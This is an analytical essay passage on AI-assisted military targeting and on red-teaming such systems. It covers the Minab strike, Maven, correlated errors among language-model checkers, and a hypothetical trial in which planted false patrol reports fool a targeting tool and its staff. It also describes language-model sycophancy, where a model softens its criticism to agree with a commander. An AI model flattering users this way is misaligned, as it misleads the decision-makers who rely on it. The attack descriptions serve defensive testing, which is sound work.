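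Minab also can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more common, because American forces made them before they had Maven. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA, working partly from outdated maps, mistook it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people, and to the 2021 strike in Kabul. These cases show that people can make terrible targeting errors without relying much on software, but not how often they do, since nobody has published a count of all the strikes in which the records were wrong.

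In *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 Airwars study, Shabibi tries to look beyond individual cases by examining Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer-vision software in December 2017. The study reports that civilian harm increased afterward and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that AI targeting automatically protects civilians.

The study is much weaker evidence that AI caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps Maven's role in individual strikes secret, so the study relies on when the software arrived. Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, for example, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. If commanders launched twice as many strikes and each harmed as many civilians as before, total harm would double even if the software had no effect on accuracy. AI might still have contributed to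 the increase if it made the extra strikes possible.

The Somali strikes also differ from Minab in what the software was doing. Early Maven searched drone video for people and vehicles, while the school was a fixed building in an old file. A closer example of AI leading directly to a strike is the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Maven was correct that there was a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

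If the Pentagon disclosed which strikes had used Maven, researchers could compare strikes with and without it in the same country and months, under the same rules. This would help them separate the effect of the software from that of a decision to bomb more often.

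## Using AI to criticise plans

Software that compares old and new satellite images could have flagged the changes at the school before the Minab strike. But reviewers usually requested such a comparison only after noticing something odd about a target. As Albergotti points out, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect anything until they had compared the images. An AI critic can check every target without waiting for someone to become suspicious, and a language model can also criticise the plan behind the targets.

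### Four jobs for an AI critic

| Job | What the staff put in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| List assumptions | The plan, the orders behind it and the source of each claim | The claims that the plan depends on |
| Write a premortem | The plan and a statement that it has failed | Possible reasons for the failure |
| Play the adversary | The enemy's forces, its aims and what it knows | The enemy's likely next move |
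| Check another tool's output | A nomination or draft plan, and sources the tool did not use | Conflicts for a person to resolve |

Listing assumptions suits a language model because much of the work is reading. A model could review 6,000 options much faster than the division's analytic red team. But the most important assumption at the river, that the AI tool's picture is sound, is not stated in the plan. The model is more likely to find it if the staff include the source of each claim.

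A model's premortem will probably be broad but generic. The model can draw on many accounts of failed defences, but it can't account for the division's only spare platoon guarding the ammunition route unless somebody includes that detail in the prompt.

Staff who use a model as a red cell to play the enemy have to be careful about what they show it. If they show it the division's whole plan, it may counter moves that a real enemy could not foresee. It may also have tendencies that the enemy lacks. No model in Payne's crisis games ever chose a concession, so a model playing the enemy at the river might never call off the crossing.

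In these three jobs, the model reworks what the staff supplied and what it learned in training. Checking a tool's output against separate sources brings in new evidence, such as a business listing that shows a school at a target's address.

A critic's instructions also affect what it can find. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) gives the prompt for a devil's advocate in groups choosing between applicants. The model had to state the group's current favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons for the rival in no more than 75 words. It could not invent facts or suggest that some attributes mattered more than others. The ban on inventing facts would be useful in any headquarters, but the ban on ranking attributes would be a handicap. The critic could point out that a plan ignores bridging units but could not argue that they matter more than trucks.

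### Central Command's checks since Minab

Central Command now uses AI to check the intelligence behind its targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

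Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases. A flag therefore helps only if somebody acts on it, and the same error can reappear on a later target list unless somebody also corrects the database entry.

The Yeshiva World gives no figures for how many errors the new checks catch, but an invented example shows what the reviewers might face. Suppose that 13 of the 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days had records as wrong as the school's, and that the AI flags 80 percent of such records and 5 percent of sound ones. It would flag about 10 real errors and 650 sound records, so only one flag in 63 would be real. At 30 minutes each, the flags would take 330 hours to check, or less than nine hours a day, which one reviewer could do in a 12-hour shift. Finding ten such errors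 would easily justify that time. Keeping the reviewer attentive would be harder, because someone who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next flag out of habit.

The Pentagon has also unveiled an initiative on AI agents, according to The Decoder. But better checks on individual targets would still not show whether striking them helps to win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that targeting systems do not address that question. He thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

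### Groups that argued with a language model

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups received a recommendation from an AI model, and a language model then argued against either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. The results suggested that arguing against the AI's recommendation could help groups rely on the AI more appropriately. The division might therefore do better to have its critic argue against the tool's nominations than against the majority opinion among staff.

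Later work has studied groups in which some members have more power than others. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said after the discussion that the AI devil's advocate had made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member saw no point in the extra mental effort if the outcome was the same. These interviews are useful evidence of how the discussions felt, but they can't show whether the decisions improved.

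*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested a more direct way to help dissenters. It compared an ordinary group chat with two versions of a devil's advocate built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one version, the AI generated its own rebuttals to the majority. In the other, the dissenting member could also send it arguments privately, and the AI paraphrased them in its own messages so that the other members wouldn't know who had made them.

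At the river, a junior analyst could use such a channel to report that one sensor had performed poorly last week without contradicting a colonel in public. But in Nemeth's experiments, sincere dissent was more persuasive than assigned dissent, so the colonel might discount the paraphrase as one more objection from a machine instructed to object. A claim with details that someone can verify, such as the sensor's name and the dates of the bad reports, would lose less force.

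### Agreeing with the user

A language model may also soften its criticism to suit the person asking. This sycophancy can arise because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. If a commander writes "I expect the crossing in the north, so check my reasoning", the model may agree, and then also agree with a captain who submits the same evidence but expects the crossing in the south.

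The staff can test for this by submitting the same plan to the model twice, once as the commander's favourite and once as an option the commander dislikes. If the model's assessment changes, the staff should not rely on it. They could also hide their own preferences, for example by asking the model to compare two unlabelled plans.

Ordering the model to object reduces this problem but creates another one, since the model will then probably find fault with good plans too. Suppose that one plan in five has a serious flaw, and that the model raises a serious-sounding objection to 95 percent of flawed plans and 90 percent of sound ones. The chance that a plan is flawed, given that the model has objected to it, is

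(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

The model's objection raised the commander's estimate only from 20 to 21 percent, so the fact that it objected is almost uninformative. The content of the objection may still be useful if it is specific. "The bridging units may be closer than two days away" gives a patrol something to look for, unlike "the enemy may adapt", which applies to any plan.

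### When two checkers miss the same fault

An obvious safeguard is to have a second model check the first one's work. This helps much less if both tend to miss the same faults. If each checker misses a share m of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always miss the same ones), the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each misses 20 percent and they are independent, both miss 4 percent. If the correlation is 0.5, both miss

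0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12,

or 12 percent. Out of 30 wrong nominations a day, one checker would miss six on average, two independent checkers would miss 1.2, and the correlated pair would miss 3.6.

A worse second checker can be more useful than a better one if its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's. If a model misses 20 percent of the faults in a plan and a patrol independently misses 40 percent, only 8 percent would be missed by both.

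Language models seem to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. A headquarters that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less independent criticism than it expects.

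Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the grader's own company, which is a good reason not to have one company's models both draft and criticise a plan.

A majority vote among several models can overrule one that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A staff could make better use of several models by rechecking a point when even one model disagrees, although this would produce more false alarms.

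Asking one model the same question many times is also weak protection. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which 53 people on a graduate course put each question to a model 50 times. On a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and newer models are much stronger, so this error rate probably doesn't apply to them. But repeating a question still can't correct a misconception that affects every answer.

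Choosing AI critics that give the division different-sounding advice may not stop them from making the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how similar 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts were in meaning, and used a file-compression program to detect shared patterns in the text. It then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most shared patterns and 0.086 for those with the fewest. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139).

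None of these figures can go straight into the formula as ρ. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, but only four of those are the same questions. Their misses are independent, so ρ is zero, even if they give identical wrong answers to all four. The division would have to measure ρ by planting faults. If each checker missed 20 of 100 planted faults and both missed the same ten, ρ would be

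(0.10 − 0.04) / 0.16 ≈ 0.38.

The checkers' data matter at least as much as their training. If two completely different models are given only the same outdated record, both will probably classify the school as a naval building. Tieman and Markou recommend comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory and tools, rather than models alone. For target checks, giving the second model current satellite images would probably help more than buying it from another company.

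### Cheap criticism and the duty to answer

An AI critic's main advantage is that it can keep working as a plan changes. A human red team may see the river plan once or twice, while a model could list the plan's assumptions again after every revision. It could also serve far more users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Army's 235 red-team positions could review only a small fraction of these users' work.

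A model also has no career to risk by criticising a general's favourite option. This makes its criticism easy to get, but officers can easily ignore it because they know the model risked nothing. An officer who takes up one of its objections and argues for it will probably have more influence than the model.

An AI's objections to a plan may be fluent but shallow. Gerber warns that AI in planning can produce confident output from assumptions that nobody has validated, and an AI critic can do this as easily as an AI planner. Still, a generic objection is sometimes right. At a conference that Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the department had underestimated how long past wars would last and questioned whether its supply chains could sustain months or years of fighting. Almost any model could have raised that objection to a plan for a short war.

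Getting somebody to act on the criticism is harder. Gerber writes that when red-team findings reach commanders only as optional briefings, "warnings become noise". An AI critic could make this worse by raising too many objections. If it raised 200 a day and each took five minutes to answer, the staff would spend almost 17 hours a day on replies. The division could limit it to five objections a day, require each to name the evidence that would settle it, and assign an officer to reply in writing. The officer would have to write the replies personally, because a busy staff would be tempted to leave them to another model.

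## Choosing and combining red teams for an AI-enabled concept of operations

An AI critic can raise objections at any time, but the division has only one analytic red team and can use a technical red team for only two weeks. The commander has to decide which team starts, what each should look for, and whether they should work together.

### Which team should start

The argument for attacking the system first is that a compromised tool invalidates any plan that relies on it. Five of the division's eight key assumptions come from the AI tool. If the enemy can put false vehicles into the tool's picture, an analytic team that starts from this picture will reach false conclusions, however well it reasons. Developers may also need weeks to retrain a model, so the division would probably have to go into battle with any weakness that the technical team found the day before.

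A successful attack is also harder to dismiss than an argument, although people sometimes still dismiss it. The Pentagon inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined what military organisations had done about weaknesses that cyber red teams had found in their systems. They had fixed some, partly fixed others and left the rest. One reason was that they had not assessed how the weaknesses affected their missions, which is hard to do without looking at a plan.

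People who would challenge the plan first reply that a secure tool can serve a bad plan. The division's tool, for example, could be secure but keep directing the artillery at trucks while the bridging units reached the river. An analytic team might find this problem in an afternoon and could then tell the technical team to include bridging equipment in its tests. But an analytic team working alone might approve an otherwise sensible plan that depends on a classifier any camouflage net would defeat.

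Each team's findings may force the other to repeat its work, so the quicker one should usually go first. Say that the plan review takes one day and the attack takes 14, and that there is a 30 percent chance that the review changes the plan so much that an earlier attack would have tested the wrong thing. Attacking first then takes

14 + 1 + 0.3 × 14 = 19.2 days

on average. Reviewing first takes 15 days, or 16 if the attack always forces a second review. The order should change if the staff have reason to think that somebody has already broken into the tool. In that case they should disconnect it and look for the intruder before they discuss anything else.

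### Testing people, tools and procedures together

A third position is that testing the parts separately will miss failures that arise between them. At Minab, the analyst's tool and the target database might each have passed a test, even though nothing linked them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) quotes a national commission on AI, which concluded in 2021 that confidence in AI systems requires assurance about how they perform with people and with other systems, and that traditional testing is an inefficient way to provide that assurance.

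In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in models. They want it to cover three levels. The micro level is the model itself, where technical red teams normally work. The macro level is the system's whole life, in seven stages from inception to retirement. At inception, for example, the team asks whether the problem needs AI, and at the design stage it asks how users might come to rely too much on the system. The meta level is the interactions between the technology, the organisation and the setting.

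Their six recommendations are abstract, but each has a fairly concrete meaning for the division.

| Recommendation | What it could mean at the river |
|---|---|
| Examine how components interact | Follow one report from the sensor to the order to fire |
| Pair red teaming with ordinary testing | Measure the tool's accuracy without an attack as well as with one |
| Share findings through a common reporting system | Warn other divisions with the same model about the net that hid vehicles |
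| Pass findings both ways between the macro and micro levels | Planners tell the attackers to test bridging equipment, and the results go back to the planners |
| Model threats that emerge from interactions | Ask how an enemy could exploit two AI tools that accept each other's output |
| Monitor for changes in behaviour | Track the share of nominations that patrols confirm each week |

The fourth recommendation is probably the most useful, because the analytic and technical teams need each other's results. The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and it deals mainly with generative AI. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their approach would require organisations to change how departments work together, that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to AI, and that somebody still has to build the software for tracing weaknesses across a system. Covering all seven stages would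 also be far too much for six people reviewing a plan before a battle.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, draws similar conclusions from the Pentagon's experience of testing. At the study's launch, covered in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Wallin described a DARPA dogfighting program that beat a human pilot in simulation. When the researchers put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot on board, many of the new manoeuvres that had excited them made the pilots switch it off. The software and the pilots were both capable, but nobody had found out early enough what the pilots would accept.

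CNAS therefore recommends placing operators with developers early and having programme offices develop performance measures with testers and operators. Technical scores may not track success in an operation. A developer might report the share of vehicles that a classifier finds, while the division needs to know how many bridging units will reach the river. The study also recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common simulation tools, which could include models of the enemy, and write contracts that reveal any "hidden AI". The division can't list what its plan depends on if, for example, the software that removes duplicate reports contains a model that nobody mentioned. A second CNAS study (2025) covers problems that arise when several such systems operate in the same place.

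Joint tests are expensive, so a force can run only a few. When a failure occurs, it can be hard to tell which part caused it. Organisers may also be tempted to restrain the opposing side so that the event can continue. American forces have had these problems before.

### J9901 and the missile launchers

In 1999 and 2000, the first US joint experiment, J9901, tested a concept rather like the division's. John Sandoz's *Red Teaming: A Means to Military Transformation* (2001) describes the experiment. The concept, set in about 2015, was to find and destroy mobile ballistic-missile launchers, ideally before they fired. Simulated sensors sent data to a cell of analysts, who tracked each target, asked for more coverage when they needed it and passed targets on for attack.

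Sandoz headed the red team, which had three parts. Experts worked out which missiles and countermeasures an enemy might have by 2015. Planners wrote the firing and resupply plans, and operators moved the simulated launchers and could change tactics during play. The operators were a red cell because they played the enemy, but the experts also looked for technical ways to defeat the sensors. In discussions before the simulation, the two sides took turns explaining their intended moves while the other side listened and improved its own ideas.

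As the American side got better at tracking launchers, the red side turned to deception, fired in salvos and used towns more often as staging areas. These changes degraded the sensors' performance, and the American side responded with new tactics, an exchange that a fixed list of attacks would not have produced.

The rules required the red side to keep firing at a certain tempo. It could not launch from towns or forests or use its air defences aggressively, and in some trials it could not make full use of hidden reload sites. Some of these limits were reasonable, because the organisers wanted to study how the cell managed its sensors, and heavy attacks on American forces would have interfered with that.

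The simulation software's limit on ordinary traffic matters more. If the sensors detect all ten launchers in an area and mistake 1 percent of other vehicles for launchers, the cell gets ten real launchers and one false alarm when there are 100 other vehicles on the roads, but 100 false alarms when there are 10,000. A concept that looks excellent in a simulation with little traffic can therefore fail near a city.

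Sandoz gives no figures for how much the sensors' performance fell, so J9901 is better evidence about how to run such a trial than about how well the concept worked. The paper recommends that organisers involve the red team while writing the scenario and interview the players after the trial. It also favours running many trials, ideally with different teams, because a single result may reflect one team's habits.

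### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was much larger. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* reports that it involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined live and simulated forces. It cost $250 million. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly that drew on a large database about the enemy. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force and described the experience in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002).

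Because Van Riper knew that American forces were good at intercepting communications, he sent his most sensitive messages by courier and had his control towers signal to aircraft with flashing lights. He decided to strike first after watching American ships gather, receiving an ultimatum with a deadline and twice failing to open talks. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that obtained the report's release, writes that attacks from commercial ships and other unconventional methods defeated the simulated naval group in ten minutes.

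The controllers had expected the enemy to switch to mobile and satellite phones once American strikes destroyed its main communications, even though the American database already contained information about Van Riper's methods. A technical red team could have confirmed that the interception equipment worked, while an analytic team could have read the database and asked what would happen if the enemy made no calls.

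A retired naval officer assessed the losses, then reduced them by one ship after learning that the simulation had wrongly prevented some American missiles from shooting down air-launched ones. The controllers changed the result, ruling that the attack had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. By Van Riper's account, they worked backwards from what the American side needed to carry on.

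Other rules stopped the opposing force from starting significant attacks at night, because the American side had too few support staff to operate around the clock. From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers ordered air-defence radars switched on so American strikes could destroy them, and they later scripted the surrender of two islands.

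Some of this was done for practical reasons, since live units had fixed schedules. Refloating ships so that thousands of people can go on training is sensible, provided that the organisers keep and report the first result. But the command's deputy commander later claimed that the exercise had "validated" the concepts, which led Van Riper to criticise it in public. War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* advises against ever claiming this from a single wargame.

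Van Riper's way of reporting constraints is worth copying. Beside each one, he rated how much it would affect a judgment of the concepts, so readers can discount the affected results without rejecting the whole exercise. He thought the crude modelling of American infrastructure would matter little and the scripting after 29 July would matter a great deal. He rejected the missile-defence results entirely, partly because the American side had fired 67 more interceptors than it could have owned. He was a party to the dispute, however, and called his own ratings subjective.

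### Comparing people, AI and both together

A joint test also needs a comparison to show whether the AI helped. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a system that could provide one. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes the programme, MYSTIC DEPOT. Officials want software that can connect to any company's AI, test it and score the results. Experts would use it to compare workload, usability and mission performance for people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The software would also run automated attacks and simulate damaged networks.

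The three-way comparison can show whether reviewers make the tool's judgments less accurate overall, which a simple before-and-after test would hide. If reviewers judge 80 percent of nominations correctly alone and 90 percent correctly with the tool, the tool seems to help. But if the tool alone is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewers must be overruling it wrongly more often than rightly. That would be a good reason to find out what they are rejecting, but it would not justify removing them, because the errors they stop might kill civilians while the errors they add might only leave a few trucks unstruck. The division could use the method of Kahn and colleagues, who recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, to see where people changed their minds.

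The programme also asks companies to explain how they would identify the capabilities that matter for a mission and turn them into measurable tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. This is partly a question for an analytic red team, because a company that wrongly thinks the division's mission is to find trucks will design its test around finding trucks. Somebody should therefore challenge the test before anyone runs it. Companies had until 24 March to respond, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced an award.

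### From five claims to a set of tests

The division can start now with the five claims behind its concept of operations. The staff first rewrite each claim so that testers could show it to be false. For example, "The reviewers catch the model's errors" is too vague to test, so it could become "The reviewers catch at least 80 percent of plausible false targets at battle pace."

Next, the staff decide before the test what result would refute the claim. If testers plant 50 false targets and the true catch rate is 80 percent, the reviewers will catch 34 or fewer only about 3 percent of the time, so the commander could agree in advance to treat 34 or fewer as a refutation. Without such an agreement, a staff that likes its plan will be tempted to interpret even 30 catches as support for it.

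The staff then give each question to whoever can make the observation.

| Claim | Analytic team | Technical team | Operational testing | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data are current | Asks which records the plan newly depends on and when anyone last confirmed them | Puts outdated records into a copy and sees whether the software flags them | Checks a sample of nominations against patrols and new images | Changes that nobody has observed |
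| The model classifies correctly | Asks which equipment matters most and whether past tests included it | Measures accuracy against nets and decoys | Measures accuracy in realistic conditions without an attack | New equipment and untested weather |
| The reviewers catch errors | Compares the time that checks need with the time available | Supplies plausible false targets | Counts how many the reviewers reject at battle pace | Fatigue after weeks of fighting |
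| The enemy cannot manipulate the tool | Asks what the enemy knows and wants the division to believe | Attacks the sensors, data, model and messages | Sees whether staff notice an attack and recover | Methods that the attackers did not try |
| Striking these targets serves the mission | Argues for other objectives and asks what would change the choice | Shows which enemy units the tool can't find | Plays the plan against an opponent who is free to adapt | How the real enemy will react |

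The technical team has least to offer on the last claim and should spend little time on it. The analytic team has questions about every claim but needs the other teams to supply most of the figures. The last column is for the commander, who may want a reserve force, a patrol or a backup plan to cover each gap.

Somebody also has to answer each finding. The inspector general found in 2020 that the Pentagon had no organisation responsible for ensuring that anyone acted on cyber red teams' discoveries. In the division, the intelligence officer could answer findings about the data, and the official responsible for the tool could answer those about its accuracy and security. The operations officer, who sets the pace, should answer findings about the reviewers, and the commander has to answer those about the mission. All of them should have the same duty to record why they reject a finding.

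Finally, the staff name the changes that would make a result out of date. A new model requires them to recheck the claims about accuracy, manipulation and the reviewers, who may find its mistakes harder to spot. A faster pace affects only the claim about the reviewers. A new objective affects the claim about the mission and may also require new tests of the model. Such changes can be large and sudden. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was set to replace Anthropic as the company behind its classified AI work within weeks. Any headquarters that had tested its procedures with Anthropic's models would need to repeat the tests with the replacement.

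Smaller updates may come much more often. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the CNAS launch that updates might arrive in hours or days, and suggested that units in combat might need their own qualified testers. The division could not repeat a two-week attack after each update, but it could run a fixed set of a few hundred images and messages, and save the full trial for a new model or a large drop in the scores. The technical team should replace some of these test cases regularly, or the developers may tune the tool to pass them.

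### A false report from the southern woods

The division brings the teams together for a five-day joint trial on a copy of its system that cannot send orders to the artillery. In the simulated battle, the enemy has hidden its bridging units in the southern woods. The technical team plants a report that a friendly patrol searched the woods at four in the morning and found them empty. The report uses the right format, a real patrol's call sign and a believable route.

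The staff know that a test may take place during the month, but not when. They handle 1,000 nominations a day, as they would in battle. One officer outside both red teams knows which reports are false and can stop the trial. Afterwards, this officer deletes the false reports so that they don't stay in the records and mislead staff in the next war.

The tool accepts the report and marks the woods as clear. An intelligence analyst sees the mark and approves the updated map. The operations officer then moves the only drone watching the woods to the northern bend, and by noon the tool has drafted a course of action with no defence in the south.

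The technical team could recommend digital signatures for patrol reports. These would help against forgery, but not against a genuine patrol that had searched the wrong woods. The analytic team therefore works backwards from the decision to move the drone and interviews each person separately. The operations officer thought that the analyst had confirmed the report. The analyst thought that the tool had compared it with the patrol's planned route. The developers explain that the tool checks only the format. All of them had assumed that somebody had already checked everything on the shared map, an assumption the division had never written down.

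One report might have got through by bad luck, so the technical team plants ten over the five days. On paper, each must pass the tool, the analyst and the operations officer. If each of these checks independently stopped 70 percent of false reports, the share that got through would be

0.3³ ≈ 0.027,

or about 3 percent. In the trial, four of the ten get through. Three independent checks would let through four or more only about once in 10,000 such trials. If only one of the checks really worked, about three reports would get through on average, and four would be unsurprising. The division has three checkers but apparently only one check.

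A simple remedy is to require a named officer to speak to the patrol before anyone moves a drone or a battalion in response to a report. With 20 such reports a day and ten minutes for each call, this would take three hours and 20 minutes a day. The technical team should then try something different, such as altered drone video, because staff who have learned to call patrols may still trust video.

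The trial does not yet show that the AI tool made matters worse. To test this, the division could give a second crew the same ten reports on paper, without the tool. If only one report got through instead of four, the shared map might be encouraging people to skip checks, but with so few reports the difference could easily be chance. The division would need to repeat the comparison with more crews before blaming the software.

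### Cost, skills, secrecy and show

Labour is not the main expense. Six people reviewing the plan for three days and eight people attacking the tool for two weeks would use 130 person-days, slightly more than 1 percent of the work a division of 10,000 soldiers does in a day. The staff in the joint trial would need to train anyway. But the effort should match the risk. Wallin worries that process will slow the Pentagon down, and points out that software for personnel records doesn't need the same tests as a weapon.

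A division with only two days could hold a one-hour premortem, run a standard set of attacks and plant five false reports during one shift. The commander would learn something important if three got through, but even if none did, the true share of such reports that get through could be as high as 45 percent.

The shortage of skilled people is harder to solve. The Pentagon had ten accredited cyber red teams in September 2019, and the inspector general found that they could not meet the demand. If ten teams did nothing but two-week tests, they could complete 260 a year, fewer than the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon work out how many teams it needs, what training they should have and which basic tools they should share, and still lists those recommendations as open. Sandoz suggests a small permanent team that borrows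 specialists for particular events, which would let the available people do more. Shanahan's idea of placing testers in each unit would also help, because they could run routine checks and leave the difficult attacks to the accredited teams.

Secrecy can weaken a test as well as protect it. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers refused one request to use simulated chemical weapons because the American response would have involved information classified above the exercise's Secret level. The opposing force lost one of its main options for a reason that would not have stopped a real enemy. Secrecy also slows learning. The National Security Archive reports that the Pentagon released part of Van Riper's account only after eleven years and reviews by five agencies.

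The division can reduce this problem by separating how an attack works from what it does. The analytic team needs to know that an enemy could insert a false patrol report, but it seldom needs the code. At least one person should have access to both teams' work, in case the technical details change the meaning of a finding. The division could also send other units with the same tool a short notice giving the model's version and the effect of the attack, even if the method stays secret.

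The last objection is that red teaming is often done for show. Majumdar and colleagues warn that it becomes "performative" unless an organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. Writing down beforehand what would count as failure makes red teaming for show harder, as does publishing the constraints beside the results. The opposing side must also have a real chance of success. Van Riper complained that in the last part of Millennium Challenge the American commander no longer faced an enemy who "could win". If the division's commander has already decided to use the tool at full pace whatever the joint trial finds, the technical team would do more good at another headquarters.
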